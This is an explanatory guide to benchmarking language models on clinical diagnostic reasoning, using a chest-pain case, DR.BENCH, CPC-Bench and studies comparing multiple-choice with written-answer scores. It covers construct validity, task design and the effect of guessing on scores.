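# How to benchmark language models on clinical diagnostic reasoning

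## What diagnostic reasoning is and what a benchmark claims to measure

A diagnostic reasoning benchmark is a set of patient cases with known answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to test how well a language model can work out what is wrong with a patient. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Diagnostic reasoning means explaining a patient's findings (symptoms, signs and test results) by gathering evidence, forming hypotheses and testing them.

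*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out that medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, which covers treatment decisions as well as diagnosis. The scoping review behind *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* found many similar terms that authors rarely defined. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to which part of a physician's work its cases test, so it helps to look at the whole of that work first.

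### From chest pain to a diagnosis

A hypothetical 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. His diagnosis follows the cycle described in *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a National Academies report by a US committee on diagnostic error. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, then repeat these steps until they know enough to act.

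The complaint alone narrows the diagnosis very little, because there are thousands of diseases and far fewer symptoms, so many diseases share each symptom. A physician knows that chest pain can come from a heart attack, acid reflux, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). This medical knowledge guides the physician's next questions. In the history, the patient says that the pain began an hour ago while he was sitting down, feels like a weight and spreads to his left arm. He smokes, takes tablets for high blood pressure, and has had no recent surgery or long journey. On examination, he is sweating, his legs look normal, and his blood pressure is the same in both arms.

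No single finding settles the diagnosis, so the physician has to integrate them, counting each one for or against several diseases at once. The spreading pressure and the smoking favour a heart attack. Normal legs and no recent surgery count against an embolism, and equal blood pressures count somewhat against a dissection. The result is a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings so far: heart attack, dissection, embolism and reflux. Reflux is the most common of the four in the population and can feel much like a heart attack. The National Academies' example of a mental shortcut gone wrong is a physician who settles on reflux when the patient is having a heart attack.

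The physician must then judge which conditions on the list to test for. Dissection and embolism look unlikely here, but both can kill quickly, so physicians test for them with much less suspicion than they would need for a harmless condition. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, takes a few minutes. It shows ST elevation, an upward shift in one part of each heartbeat's trace, in the leads that cover the underside of the heart. That usually means a blocked coronary artery. A blood test finds raised troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases.

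One disease is now much more likely than the others, so the physician checks whether it explains all the findings, a step the committee calls verification. This matters because a dissection can itself block a coronary artery and produce the same trace, and the blood thinners that help in a heart attack are dangerous in a dissection. The physician judges the risk of a dissection small enough to send the patient for catheter treatment, where imaging shows a blocked right coronary artery. The final diagnosis is an inferior ST-elevation heart attack. Treatment began before anyone was certain of the diagnosis, which is normal because physicians gather information only to reduce uncertainty enough to choose well.

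### Pattern recognition and hypothesis testing

Psychologists have two classic accounts of how physicians reason through a case. One dates from the 1970s, when Arthur Elstein and colleagues watched physicians and students interview standardized patients (people trained to play a case) while thinking aloud. The physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early, then looked for information to confirm or refute them (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*). *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides this procedure into abduction, deduction and induction. Abduction is proposing that a dissection would explain the pain. Deduction is working out that a dissection might make the blood pressure differ between the arms, and so measuring both. Induction is weighing all the results to find the most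 probable disease.

Hypothesis testing explained expertise poorly, because the students did it too, though the experts had better hypotheses. Later researchers therefore studied how physicians store what they know, which led to the second account, based on illness scripts. An illness script is a remembered picture of who gets a disease, how it develops and what signs it produces. A sweating smoker who feels a weight on his chest closely fits the script for a heart attack, so an experienced physician may think of one before asking anything. Dual-process theory joins the two accounts. In this theory, fast, largely unconscious recognition (System 1) supplies hypotheses, and slow, deliberate analysis (System 2) checks them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a narrative review from 2026, finds little support for blaming errors on System 1, since gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about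 as much as biases do.

*Dual processing theory and experts' reasoning* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is awkward for test writers. In the experiment, 22 specialists in internal medicine answered 32 exam questions, each a short patient case ending in a request for the most likely diagnosis. They had up to a minute to read each case without seeing the options, then seven seconds to press a button from A to E. Afterwards they explained aloud how they had reached each answer. The researchers coded remarks like "So, it is clear that this patient has heart failure" as pattern recognition, and remarks that explicitly weighed B against C as analysis.

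Both routes led to correct and incorrect answers, so nobody could have told from the letter a physician chose which route they had taken. Physicians said they used recognition alone for 56% of the correct answers and 33% of the incorrect ones, and analysis alone for 7% and 16%. These figures do not prove that slower thinking reduces accuracy, because physicians probably fall back on analysis when they fail to recognise a case, and they gave these explanations after the fact.

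Medical educators have responded by testing the outcome and the process with different instruments. Multiple-choice diagnosis questions test the outcome, on the assumption that a right answer reflects right reasoning. Thampy, Willert and Ramani (2019), in *Assessing Clinical Reasoning*, reject that assumption and describe alternatives, including the script concordance test. In this test, the examinee might read that a physician suspects pulmonary embolism in a patient with chest pain, and then learn that the patient had knee surgery two weeks ago. The examinee rates how this changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain), and the examiners compare the rating with those of a panel of experts.

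Thampy's group also rebuilt practical exam stations that students had been able to pass by simple recognition. They left out some typical symptoms, added others that pointed to a second disease, and stopped students midway to ask for a differential diagnosis. When examiners score the same student's consultation, written note and oral presentation, the three scores agree poorly, perhaps because each task draws on a different part of reasoning.

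The two accounts are theories of human memory and attention, and a language model's correct diagnosis is no evidence that anything similar happened inside the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest a more modest target, which they call expressed reasoning. This is the reasoning in a response, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Where the cases come from

Benchmark builders rarely observe patients directly. Most of their cases come from four kinds of existing text.

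The most familiar test is the licensing exam. Its questions use vignettes, which are short patient cases written for an exam or a study. MedQA, a widely used collection, draws on questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A MedQA question would describe the man with chest pain in four or five sentences, nearly all of them useful. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compared MedQA with real hospital notes and found far more medical concepts in the notes, many of them irrelevant to the decision being made.

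A clinicopathological conference, or CPC, is a teaching case published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that the journal then reveals. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) compares five models on 50 CPCs. CPCs are detailed and have well-supported answers, but editors choose them because they are instructive, so an ordinary heart attack is unlikely to be included. Physicians likewise publish case reports when a patient's illness is unusual. MedR-Bench contains 1,453 structured cases drawn from such reports, including 957 about diagnosis and a substantial rare-disease subset.

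Hospital records are the fourth source. Physicians commonly write their daily notes in the SOAP format, named after its four parts. For the man with chest pain a note might contain:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports, such as an hour of heavy chest pain spreading to the left arm.
- **Objective:** what staff observe or measure, including blood pressure, the electrocardiogram and the troponin result.
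- **Assessment:** the physician's summary and interpretation, here a probable inferior heart attack.
- **Plan:** what to do about each problem, starting with urgent catheter treatment.

Patient records are closest to ordinary clinical work, but they are messy. Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2022), in *DR.BENCH*, point out that hospitals also use them for billing and that staff copy old text from one note to the next. The notes also often contain the answer, so when Gao's team wanted models to list a patient's diagnoses from a full note, they first had to remove the Plan section.

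In all four sources, even a complete record, a clinician has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which findings to mention before the model sees the text. A model that reads "blood pressure equal in both arms" therefore gets a hint that someone was considering aortic dissection.

### Classification and generation

A builder can make two broad types of task from any of these texts. In a classification task, the model chooses its answer from a fixed set of labels or options. For the man with chest pain, the model might read the history, examination and electrocardiogram and pick the most likely diagnosis from (A) acid reflux, (B) heart attack, (C) aortic dissection, (D) pulmonary embolism and (E) pneumonia. In a generation task, the model reads the same findings and writes its diagnosis, or a ranked differential, without being given any options.

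A task is classification when the model chooses from a given set of answers, even though it produces its choice as text. A model that answers the first question generates the letter B, but the task is still classification because only five answers were possible and the model saw all of them. Asking it to write "heart attack" instead of B would not change this, as long as the five options were still shown. Gao and colleagues made every task in their suite a text-generation task only in the sense that the model outputs text, and they included exam questions where the entire output was one letter.

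How open-ended a task is affects which stage of diagnosis the model has to perform. Elstein's experts differed from students in the hypotheses they generated, and a list of options gives the model hypotheses it would otherwise have to generate itself.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a model names the right disease in 70% of a benchmark's cases. What we can conclude from that score depends on its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistent the score would be across different samples of similar cases, repeated runs, and different graders. Construct validity is how well the score measures the ability it is said to measure. A quiz on spelling disease names could be very reliable but would have no construct validity as a test of diagnosis. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, warn that even abundant evidence of reliability does not remove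 the need for evidence of construct validity.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, across all subjects, and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. For an ability made of several parts, such as diagnosis, it recommends defining the parts and measuring each one separately.

Getting from a benchmark score to a claim about diagnosis usually takes several steps, which validity theory offers a way to lay out. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) writes the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. It compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can undermine the whole inference even if the others are sound. For diagnosis, assuming the grading is accurate,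 the steps are as follows.

| Step | What one concludes | Evidence the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to similar cases | The model would do about as well on new cases of the same kind | The cases were absent from its training data, come from one defined population, and are numerous enough |
| From similar cases to diagnostic reasoning | The model is good at diagnosis, beyond this one test | Results hold up with other sources, formats and scoring rules, and the tasks cover the stages of diagnosis |
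| From diagnostic reasoning to usefulness in care | Clinicians or patients should use the model | Decisions and outcomes improve, without new harms or unfairness between groups |

The first step is the most technical, and it has a difficulty particular to medicine. Elstein found that a physician's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next, and later studies found the same even within a single specialty. If the same is true of models, a score on a handful of cases is weak evidence of how a model will perform on others. Even results from a large set of CPCs support conclusions only about other CPCs.

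Alaa and colleagues tested part of the second step directly. They matched each MedQA question to ten notes by physicians at a large academic hospital who had dealt with the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right and 28% of the hospital cases. It got 29% of the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, so success on an exam question barely predicted success on the matching cases. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam questions (54%) but higher on the hospital cases (48%).

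Both models are long out of date, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and a shared drug or diagnosis is a loose criterion for calling two cases similar, so the results can't be used to judge current systems. The method is still the right one, because evidence about a test applies only to the purpose and group for which it was collected. Decades of research on licensing exams concern human candidates, who bring much to the exam that a model may lack.

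A test can pass the earlier steps and fail at the last. Cook and Hatala cite the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Physicians no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often raised in men without cancer, and because screening leads to unnecessary biopsies and finds many cancers for which treatment doesn't help the patient. A model with excellent diagnostic scores could fail in a similar way, for instance if its long and accurate differentials led physicians to order unnecessary scans. Checking for this requires a study that compares care with and without the model.

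## Dividing diagnosis into tasks

Nobody can test diagnostic reasoning directly, so a benchmark designer has to choose tasks, each with an input, an output and a scoring rule, and then argue that a model that does well on them reasons well about patients. DR.BENCH, a suite of six tasks that Gao and colleagues released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, is a useful example because its designers explained how they chose tasks to test this ability. The models they tested are very small by current standards, so the scores are out of date, but designers still face the same problems.

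### Three skills and six tasks

Gao and colleagues began with a review of 48 existing tasks for software that processes English-language patient records. They found that 47% were either named entity recognition, which means marking the words that name things like drugs and diseases, or information extraction, which means pulling out particular facts. A program can do both without diagnosing anything. For example, it can mark "chest pain" and "troponin" in a note without being able to connect them to a heart attack. An earlier version of the review, *A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2021), covered 47 tasks and linked only 38% of them to clinical decisions, such as choosing patients for a trial. None of the papers describing the tasks justified its sample size.

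To get closer to diagnosis, the team turned to research on medical education and reduced the physician's work to three skills for a language model:

- representing medical knowledge, meaning what medical terms refer to and how they relate, which the team associated with pattern recognition
- understanding and integrating the evidence in a patient's record, which they associated with deliberate analysis
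- generating diagnoses.

Gathering evidence is not among the three. In every DR.BENCH task the model receives finished text and has no way to ask for more.

The team then assigned two tasks to each skill. Three of the six tasks came from the team's own annotations of daily hospital notes, and the other three came from datasets that other researchers had built.

| Skill | Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
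| Knowledge | MedNLI | Two sentences | One of three labels |
| Knowledge | Assessment-and-plan relations | The Assessment and one item from the Plan | One of four labels |
| Evidence | emrQA | A discharge summary and a question | Words copied from the summary |
| Evidence | SOAP labelling | One line of a note, with the five lines before it | One of eight labels |
| Diagnosis | MedQA | An exam question with five options | One letter |
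| Diagnosis | Problem summarization | A daily note without its Plan, or the Assessment alone | A written list of diagnoses and problems |

MedNLI tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model reads a sentence from a patient's medical history and judges a second sentence that a physician wrote about it. For example, if the history mentions a cough with blood-streaked sputum, the statement that the patient has normal lungs is a contradiction.

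In the assessment-and-plan relations task, the model decides whether an item from the Plan deals with a main problem, a secondary problem, a problem the note doesn't mention, or no diagnosis at all. In the team's example, the Assessment describes cirrhosis and bleeding in the upper gut, and the plan item concerns anaemia. The correct label is "direct", meaning the item deals with a main problem.

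In emrQA, the model reads a discharge summary, the document that staff write when a patient leaves hospital, and answers a question by copying a phrase from it. For example, when the question is which laboratory results are relevant to a tumour's return, the model should copy "ct scan". emrQA generates its questions from templates, and most of those about obesity need only a yes or no.

SOAP labelling requires even less medical knowledge. The model reads one line of a daily note and gives it one of eight labels, showing which of the four SOAP sections it belongs to and whether it begins or continues that section. Gao and colleagues removed headings such as "Physical Exam" from the notes so that models would not learn to depend on one hospital's headings.

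The MedQA task has a closed-book version, which gives the model only the question and its five options, and an open-book version, which adds five passages retrieved from medical textbooks by keyword search. Many of the questions require something other than naming a disease. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, which tested a more recent model on 100 MedQA questions, lists choosing tests and applying treatment guidelines among the skills they cover.

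In problem summarization, the model lists the patient's current diagnoses and problems. The reference list comes from the Plan, which isn't part of the model's input.

Problem summarization is the only one of the suite's six tasks that requires the model to write diagnoses without seeing any options, although the suite is meant to test diagnostic reasoning. MedNLI, assessment-and-plan relations, SOAP labelling and MedQA are classification tasks, and in emrQA the model mostly copies text it is given.

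Even that task gives the model a good deal of help, because the Assessment often names the disease. In *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the answer was already in the input. In 1,005 intensive-care notes prepared for this task, about 49% of the medical concepts in the reference lists did not appear in the input, so a model could have copied the other half. In a second collection of notes, from a Wisconsin health system, fewer than 1% were missing, though software had picked out the reference diagnoses for that collection. A model could score well on notes like those by recognising which phrases name diseases.

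### What the T5 scores show

Gao and colleagues tested T5, a Google language model, in two sizes, with 220 million and 770 million parameters. They gave some copies extra training on research papers, medical definitions and textbooks, chains of related medical concepts, or hospital notes, which made eleven models in all. Before testing a model on a task, they trained it on examples from that task.

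| Task | Measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | Accuracy | 79.8 to 84.9 |
| Assessment-and-plan relations | Macro F1 | 72.2 to 80.1 |
| emrQA | Exact-match accuracy | 33.4 to 39.2 |
| SOAP labelling | Accuracy | 54.2 to 60.1 |
| MedQA, closed book | Accuracy | 19.3 to 23.0 |
| MedQA, open book | Accuracy | 20.4 to 24.6 |
| Summarization from the Assessment | ROUGE-L | 10.7 to 18.7 |
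| Summarization from the whole note | ROUGE-L | 2.1 to 7.6 |

The paper's text gives 5.66 as the best score for the whole note, but its results table lists 7.60, from the larger T5 with extra training on hospital notes. Macro F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds, and averages the result over the four labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. ROUGE-L measures how much of the reference wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

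The team concluded that the models could understand medical concepts and the logical relations between them, but could not combine them to solve complex problems. The scores fall as the tasks get closer to diagnosis, but the tasks differ in length, wording and metric as well as in the skill they need, so the fall could have several causes.

The fairest comparison is between MedNLI and closed-book MedQA. Both are scored by accuracy, have short inputs, and came with a little over 10,000 training examples. Random guessing would score 33% on MedNLI and 20% on MedQA. T5 reached 85% on MedNLI but barely beat guessing on MedQA, so a model can learn to classify pairs of medical sentences and still answer exam questions poorly.

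It is less clear whether T5 understood the sentence pairs. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple program to label the second sentence without seeing the first, which described the patient. The program was right 62.6% of the time, partly because physicians who had to write a false statement often wrote that something was normal. T5 scored about 17 to 22 points higher, and a better program might narrow that gap using the second sentences alone.

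Truncated inputs may also have contributed to the low emrQA scores. T5 could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the software cut off anything beyond that. An emrQA input averaged 1,093 tokens, so the models received less than half of a typical input and could not find answers in the part that was cut off.

The effect of the limit is harder to judge for summarization. Gao and colleagues report an average input of 424 tokens, but *Clinical Text Summarization*, which used a later version of the dataset, gives an average of more than 1,000 for the notes. If the higher figure is right, many models never received the laboratory results that some diagnoses depend on.

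But the limit cannot explain why scores fell when the models got the whole note, because the team placed the Assessment at the start of the input. The reference lists and the measure were also the same in both versions. In the outputs the team examined, models given more text mostly copied treatments and drugs from the Objective section. This suggests that scores fell because the models could not separate a patient's problems from everything else in the record, which physicians routinely have to do when reading a long chart.

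Comparing the summarization scores with those on other tasks is much less informative. An accuracy of 80% and a ROUGE-L of 8 measure different things, even though both are out of 100, and a correct diagnosis worded differently from the reference can get no credit under ROUGE-L. An earlier paper on the same task, *Summarizing Patients' Problems from Hospital Progress Notes Using Pre-trained Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, also compared the meanings of the generated and reference summaries and the medical concepts in them, but DR.BENCH dropped those measures.

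The best evidence that T5 could not diagnose comes from the team's reading of its answers. The team compared six models on a note that had seven reference diagnoses. Some of these were stated in the note, while others had to be inferred, such as lower gastrointestinal bleeding from abdominal pain and bright red blood. No model produced a diagnosis that had to be inferred, and one changed "leukocytosis", a raised white-cell count, to "leukaemia", a cancer. This is only one note, but it shows a failure that the ROUGE-L scores alone would not have revealed.

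### Whether component scores add up

Dividing diagnosis into skills is useful only if the skills are relevant to diagnosis. Gao and colleagues treated the first two as foundations for the third. If they are right, a model that does better on the component tasks should usually write better diagnoses.

In the DR.BENCH tables, models that did better on MedNLI tended to do worse at listing diagnoses. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between MedNLI accuracy and ROUGE-L for summaries of the Assessment is about −0.6, where 1 would mean the same ranking on both and −1 the reverse. At both model sizes, SciFive, the version of T5 trained on research papers, had the best MedNLI score and the worst summarization score. The best summarizer, the smaller T5 trained on hospital notes, was second from last on MedNLI. For summaries of the whole note, the correlation is about −0.2.

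Eleven versions of one model are a small sample, and many of the differences between them are within the margin of error. Training on hospital notes may also have taught a model to phrase diagnoses as hospital physicians do, which raises ROUGE-L even if the diagnoses are no better. The negative correlation is therefore poor evidence that knowledge makes models worse at diagnosis, but it does mean that nobody could have used these MedNLI scores to pick the best model for writing diagnoses.

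Later work on the summarization task used stronger models. *Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that drew eight teams. The competition had 768 notes for training and 300 for evaluation, according to PhysioNet's *BioNLP Workshop 2023* (2023). In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, which powered early versions of ChatGPT, listed diagnoses for 186 of the competition's notes and explained its choices. Reviewers graded every diagnosis and every sentence of explanation.

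The component grades were high. The reviewers found that 94.3% of sentences showed little or no sign that the model had misread the note, and 92.7% showed little or no sign of wrong medical knowledge. They judged the reasoning steps sound in 74%. But only 14.5% of the lists contained every diagnosis a clinician would have considered.

The instructions probably caused some of these omissions. The researchers asked for the top three diagnoses of each kind, direct and indirect, and left out the Objective section, which contains the test results. The model omitted a diagnosis directly related to the note in only 14.0% of the lists. The gap between the component grades and the complete lists therefore looks worse than it was, but the instructions didn't cause all of it.

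Whole notes are sound less often than single sentences partly because errors accumulate. GPT-3.5 wrote between four and five sentences per note. If each sentence has a 74% chance of containing sound reasoning, and errors are independent, the chance that four sentences are all sound is 0.74⁴, or about 30%. Under the same assumption, a model that performs each of three necessary steps correctly 90% of the time will complete all three in about 73% of cases, although its average component score is 90%.

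Errors at different steps are seldom independent. A model may fail every step on the same confusing case, which makes its overall success rate higher than the product of its success rates on the individual steps. It may also skip a step, as a physician does when recognising a heart attack before analysing anything. The benchmark designer therefore has to measure diagnostic accuracy directly rather than calculate it from the component scores.

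Averaging the component scores is even riskier, because a high score on one can offset a low score on another. A physician who understands every line about the man with chest pain but never thinks of an aortic dissection will still miss it.

Experiments can give better evidence than correlations about which components matter. If knowledge contributes to diagnosis, giving a model more of it should improve its diagnoses. In their study of knowledge graphs, Gao and colleagues searched a medical database for chains of concepts connected to a patient's findings and added them to T5's input. This version of T5 scored highest on both wording and medical concepts among the systems they compared.

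General medical training has a weaker record. DR.BENCH found that extra training on textbooks and articles did not help T5 with MedQA. Ren and colleagues found that specialised training improved newer models' exam results, but the gains didn't carry over to MR-Bench, their own test based on clinical work. Knowledge seems to help most when it is relevant to the patient, and a test of general knowledge would not measure that.

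### Ten tasks from one kind of case

Designers of newer suites still match tasks to skills. *PsychiatryBench*, for example, has separate tasks for diagnosis, treatment decisions and managing a patient over time. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CPC-Bench, whose designers, unlike those of DR.BENCH, started with one kind of case, the CPC, and divided it into many tasks.

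The benchmark draws on 7,102 clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) published since 1923. Ten physicians marked up a sample, dividing each patient's story into events and noting which test results were normal, and a language model then did the same for the rest. The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. Nine of the tasks come from the CPCs, and the tenth, the Image Challenge, is a separate picture quiz from the journal that published them.

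| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | The full case presentation | Ten ranked diagnoses |
| Diagnostic touchpoints | The presentation in up to five instalments | Ten ranked diagnoses after each |
| Information omission | The presentation without its normal findings | Ten ranked diagnoses |
| Visual differential diagnosis | Only the images and tables | Ten ranked diagnoses |
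| Clinical reasoning | The full presentation | Ten ranked diagnoses, with evidence for and against each |
| Testing plan | The full presentation | The next test or management step |
| Literature search | A passage with its citation removed | Ten ranked citations |
| Question answering | A question about the case and five options | One letter |
| Visual question answering | A question about an image and five options | One letter |
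| *NEJM* Image Challenge | An image, usually with a vignette, and five options | One letter |

In seven of the ten tasks, the model writes its answer, and a model judge compares it with the published one. For the testing plan, the judge gives 2 points if the plan includes what the physicians did, 1 if it is different but would have helped, and 0 if it would not have helped.

To score the clinical reasoning task, Buckley and colleagues break the expert's discussion into triples, each containing a diagnosis, a finding, and whether the finding counts for or against the diagnosis. For the man with chest pain, one triple would be (aortic dissection, equal blood pressures, against). They extract triples from the model's answer in the same way and count the matches. Recall is the share of the expert's triples that the model also gave, and precision is the share of the model's triples that match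 the expert's. A model could name the right disease and still score poorly because it overlooked the evidence against the alternatives.

Five of the tasks use the same 377 cases and the visual differential uses 356 of them, which makes some comparisons much easier to interpret than those in DR.BENCH. For example, the information omission task differs from the differential diagnosis task only in leaving out the normal findings, which lowered the share of cases in which the model's first choice was correct by about 2 to 3 percentage points. In DR.BENCH, MedNLI and MedQA differ in the source of the text, its length, the question and the possible answers.

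The touchpoints task also showed that most of the difference between OpenAI's o3 and its older model GPT-4o appeared as the evidence accumulated, which a single final score could not reveal. After the first event in each case, the correct diagnosis was somewhere on o3's list in 27% of cases and on GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth event, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o only 15.

Even when tasks share the same cases, an overall score can give some tasks much more weight than others. Buckley and colleagues report an overall score for the text tasks in which every question counts equally. The multiple-choice task has 1,869 test questions and the differential diagnosis task has 377 cases, so the multiple-choice task counts about five times as much.

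Their own system, CaBot, adds a search tool for medical literature to o3. It scored 81% overall, against 76% for o3 alone. On the 659 literature questions, CaBot found the right source 54% of the time and o3 27%, a difference of about 178 correct answers. Judging by the task sizes, this difference would account for most of CaBot's overall lead. Finding the right paper is a useful skill, but it is different from diagnosis, so the overall scores are weak evidence that CaBot diagnoses better than o3.

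Relying on CPCs also limits the conclusions to similar cases, however many tasks the suite contains. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that no task directly tests summarization, reasoning over long records, or use of the structured data that hospitals store. DR.BENCH does test summarization, using ordinary hospital notes.

### Choosing tasks for a new benchmark

Both suites suggest a procedure for designing a benchmark or judging someone else's. Suppose a hospital wants to test models on patients like the man with chest pain.

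1. State the claim that a good score should support, including the patients, the information available and the output. For example: "Given the history, examination and first test results of an adult who comes to an emergency department with chest pain, the model writes a ranked differential that includes the dangerous causes." A phrase like "good at diagnostic reasoning" is too vague to show which tasks are missing.

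2. List the skills by following a real case from the first complaint to the diagnosis and writing down each thing the clinician had to do. For this claim they include knowing the causes of chest pain, weighing findings for and against each cause, ranking the causes, and keeping an unlikely but deadly one on the list. Physicians who treat such patients should check the list, since a designer working from available datasets tends to list the skills those datasets happen to test.

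3. Assign a task to each skill, and check that a model without the skill would fail it. Run a version with the patient's findings removed, as Herlihy and Rudinger did. Count how often the answer already appears in the text, and make sure that the whole input fits within the model's limit. Changing the output may be enough to repair a weak task: *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* used 518 MedQA questions in a version without options, and *DiagnosisArena* (2025) found that models did much worse on its cases without them. Use the same cases for several tasks where possible, and include one task in which the model has to do the whole job in the claim. Report the scores separately, so that readers can see whether the components predict the whole.

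4. Compare the list of skills with the list of tasks. Every skill without a task needs either a new task or a narrower claim.

The last step is easiest with a table. This one compares the stages of the chest pain case, plus reading a long chart, with the two suites.

| What the clinician does | DR.BENCH | CPC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to ask and examine | No task | No task |
| Recalls which diseases fit a finding | MedQA, and MedNLI in part | Question answering |
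| Weighs findings for and against each disease | MedQA, but only the final letter counts | Clinical reasoning |
| Writes a ranked differential | No task | Differential diagnosis |
| Chooses the next test | Some MedQA questions | Testing plan |
| Revises the differential as results arrive | No task | Diagnostic touchpoints |
| Checks that the diagnosis explains every finding | No task | Clinical reasoning, in part |
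| Picks out current problems from a long record | Problem summarization | No task |

The top row is empty for both suites. In the touchpoints task, the model gets the findings in stages but cannot choose them. A hospital that built its chest pain test this way could claim that a model interprets findings a clinician has already collected. To claim that the model could also take the history, the hospital would need a task in which the model asks the questions.

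## Choosing the answer format: picking from a list or writing a diagnosis

A hospital testing models on chest pain cases can have the model pick from five diagnoses or write its own. Picking from a list makes grading exact, but the list gives the model help that clinicians don't get. If the model writes its own diagnosis, someone has to decide whether "heart attack" is close enough to "inferior ST-elevation heart attack".

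### What the options give away

Besides supplying the hypotheses, a list of options guarantees that one of them is right, so the model can work by elimination. For the man with chest pain, the electrocardiogram and troponin result make reflux and pneumonia unlikely, leaving three of the five options. A model that can't distinguish between those three still has a one-in-three chance of answering correctly.

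A simple calculation shows how much guessing alone can add. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share p of the questions, gets all of those right, and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is:

observed score = p + (1 − p)/k

If a model knows the answer to a share p of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random, a score of 60% means that 0.60 = p + (1 − p)/4, so p = 0.35/0.75, or about 47%. With the same score, p is 50% for five options and about 56% for ten. Some exams correct for guessing by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options. On 100 four-option questions, 60 right and 40 wrong answers then earn 60 − 40/3, or about 47 marks.

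The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, which is wrong if the model can eliminate some options. If it can always rule out two of the four when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses between the other two, so 0.60 = p + (1 − p)/2 and p is 20%. Ruling out diseases also takes medical knowledge, but it is a different skill from naming the right one.

Wrong beliefs can make the correction for guessing too large. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve current models 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed the same 107, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same wrong answer, far more agreement than random guessing would produce. Some of those answer keys may be wrong, but a confidently mistaken model isn't guessing, and the formula then deducts marks the model earned through knowledge. The correction is best used as a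 rough estimate of how much blind guessing adds to a score, and it can't predict how the model would do without the options.

### The same questions without options

To find out, researchers have to ask the questions again without the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 four-option questions from an Indian entrance exam, a US exam-practice site and MedQA. The models wrote short answers, and a model judge compared each one with the official answer. The table shows some of the results, with the guessing correction added.

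| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 86.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 86.1% | 60.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 81.5% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 79.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 69.9% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 50.4% | 30.1% |
| Mean of all twelve models | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% |

Blind guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points that the average model lost. On MedQA alone, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 94.7% to 76.5%, although correcting for guessing would have taken off less than 2 points. The format also changed the models' ranking on the same questions. MedGemma 27B, a Google model trained for medicine, beat GPT-OSS 20B by almost 9 points with the options and trailed it slightly without them.

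The other 25 points can't be attributed solely to elimination and recognition, because more than the options changed. Some of the questions make little sense without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, which has many correct answers when there is no list to choose from. The average fall was largest on the Indian exam, which mostly tests single facts, at about 36 points, compared with 28 to 29 on the other two collections.

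The models also seem to have reasoned much less when they wrote their answers. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options, counting both the prompt and the response, and about 180 without them, which leaves little room for anything beyond the question and a short answer. Token use fell most steeply, by roughly 90%, for the two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B, which also lost the most accuracy (37 to 40 points). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but these models may instead have lost accuracy because they reasoned less before answering.

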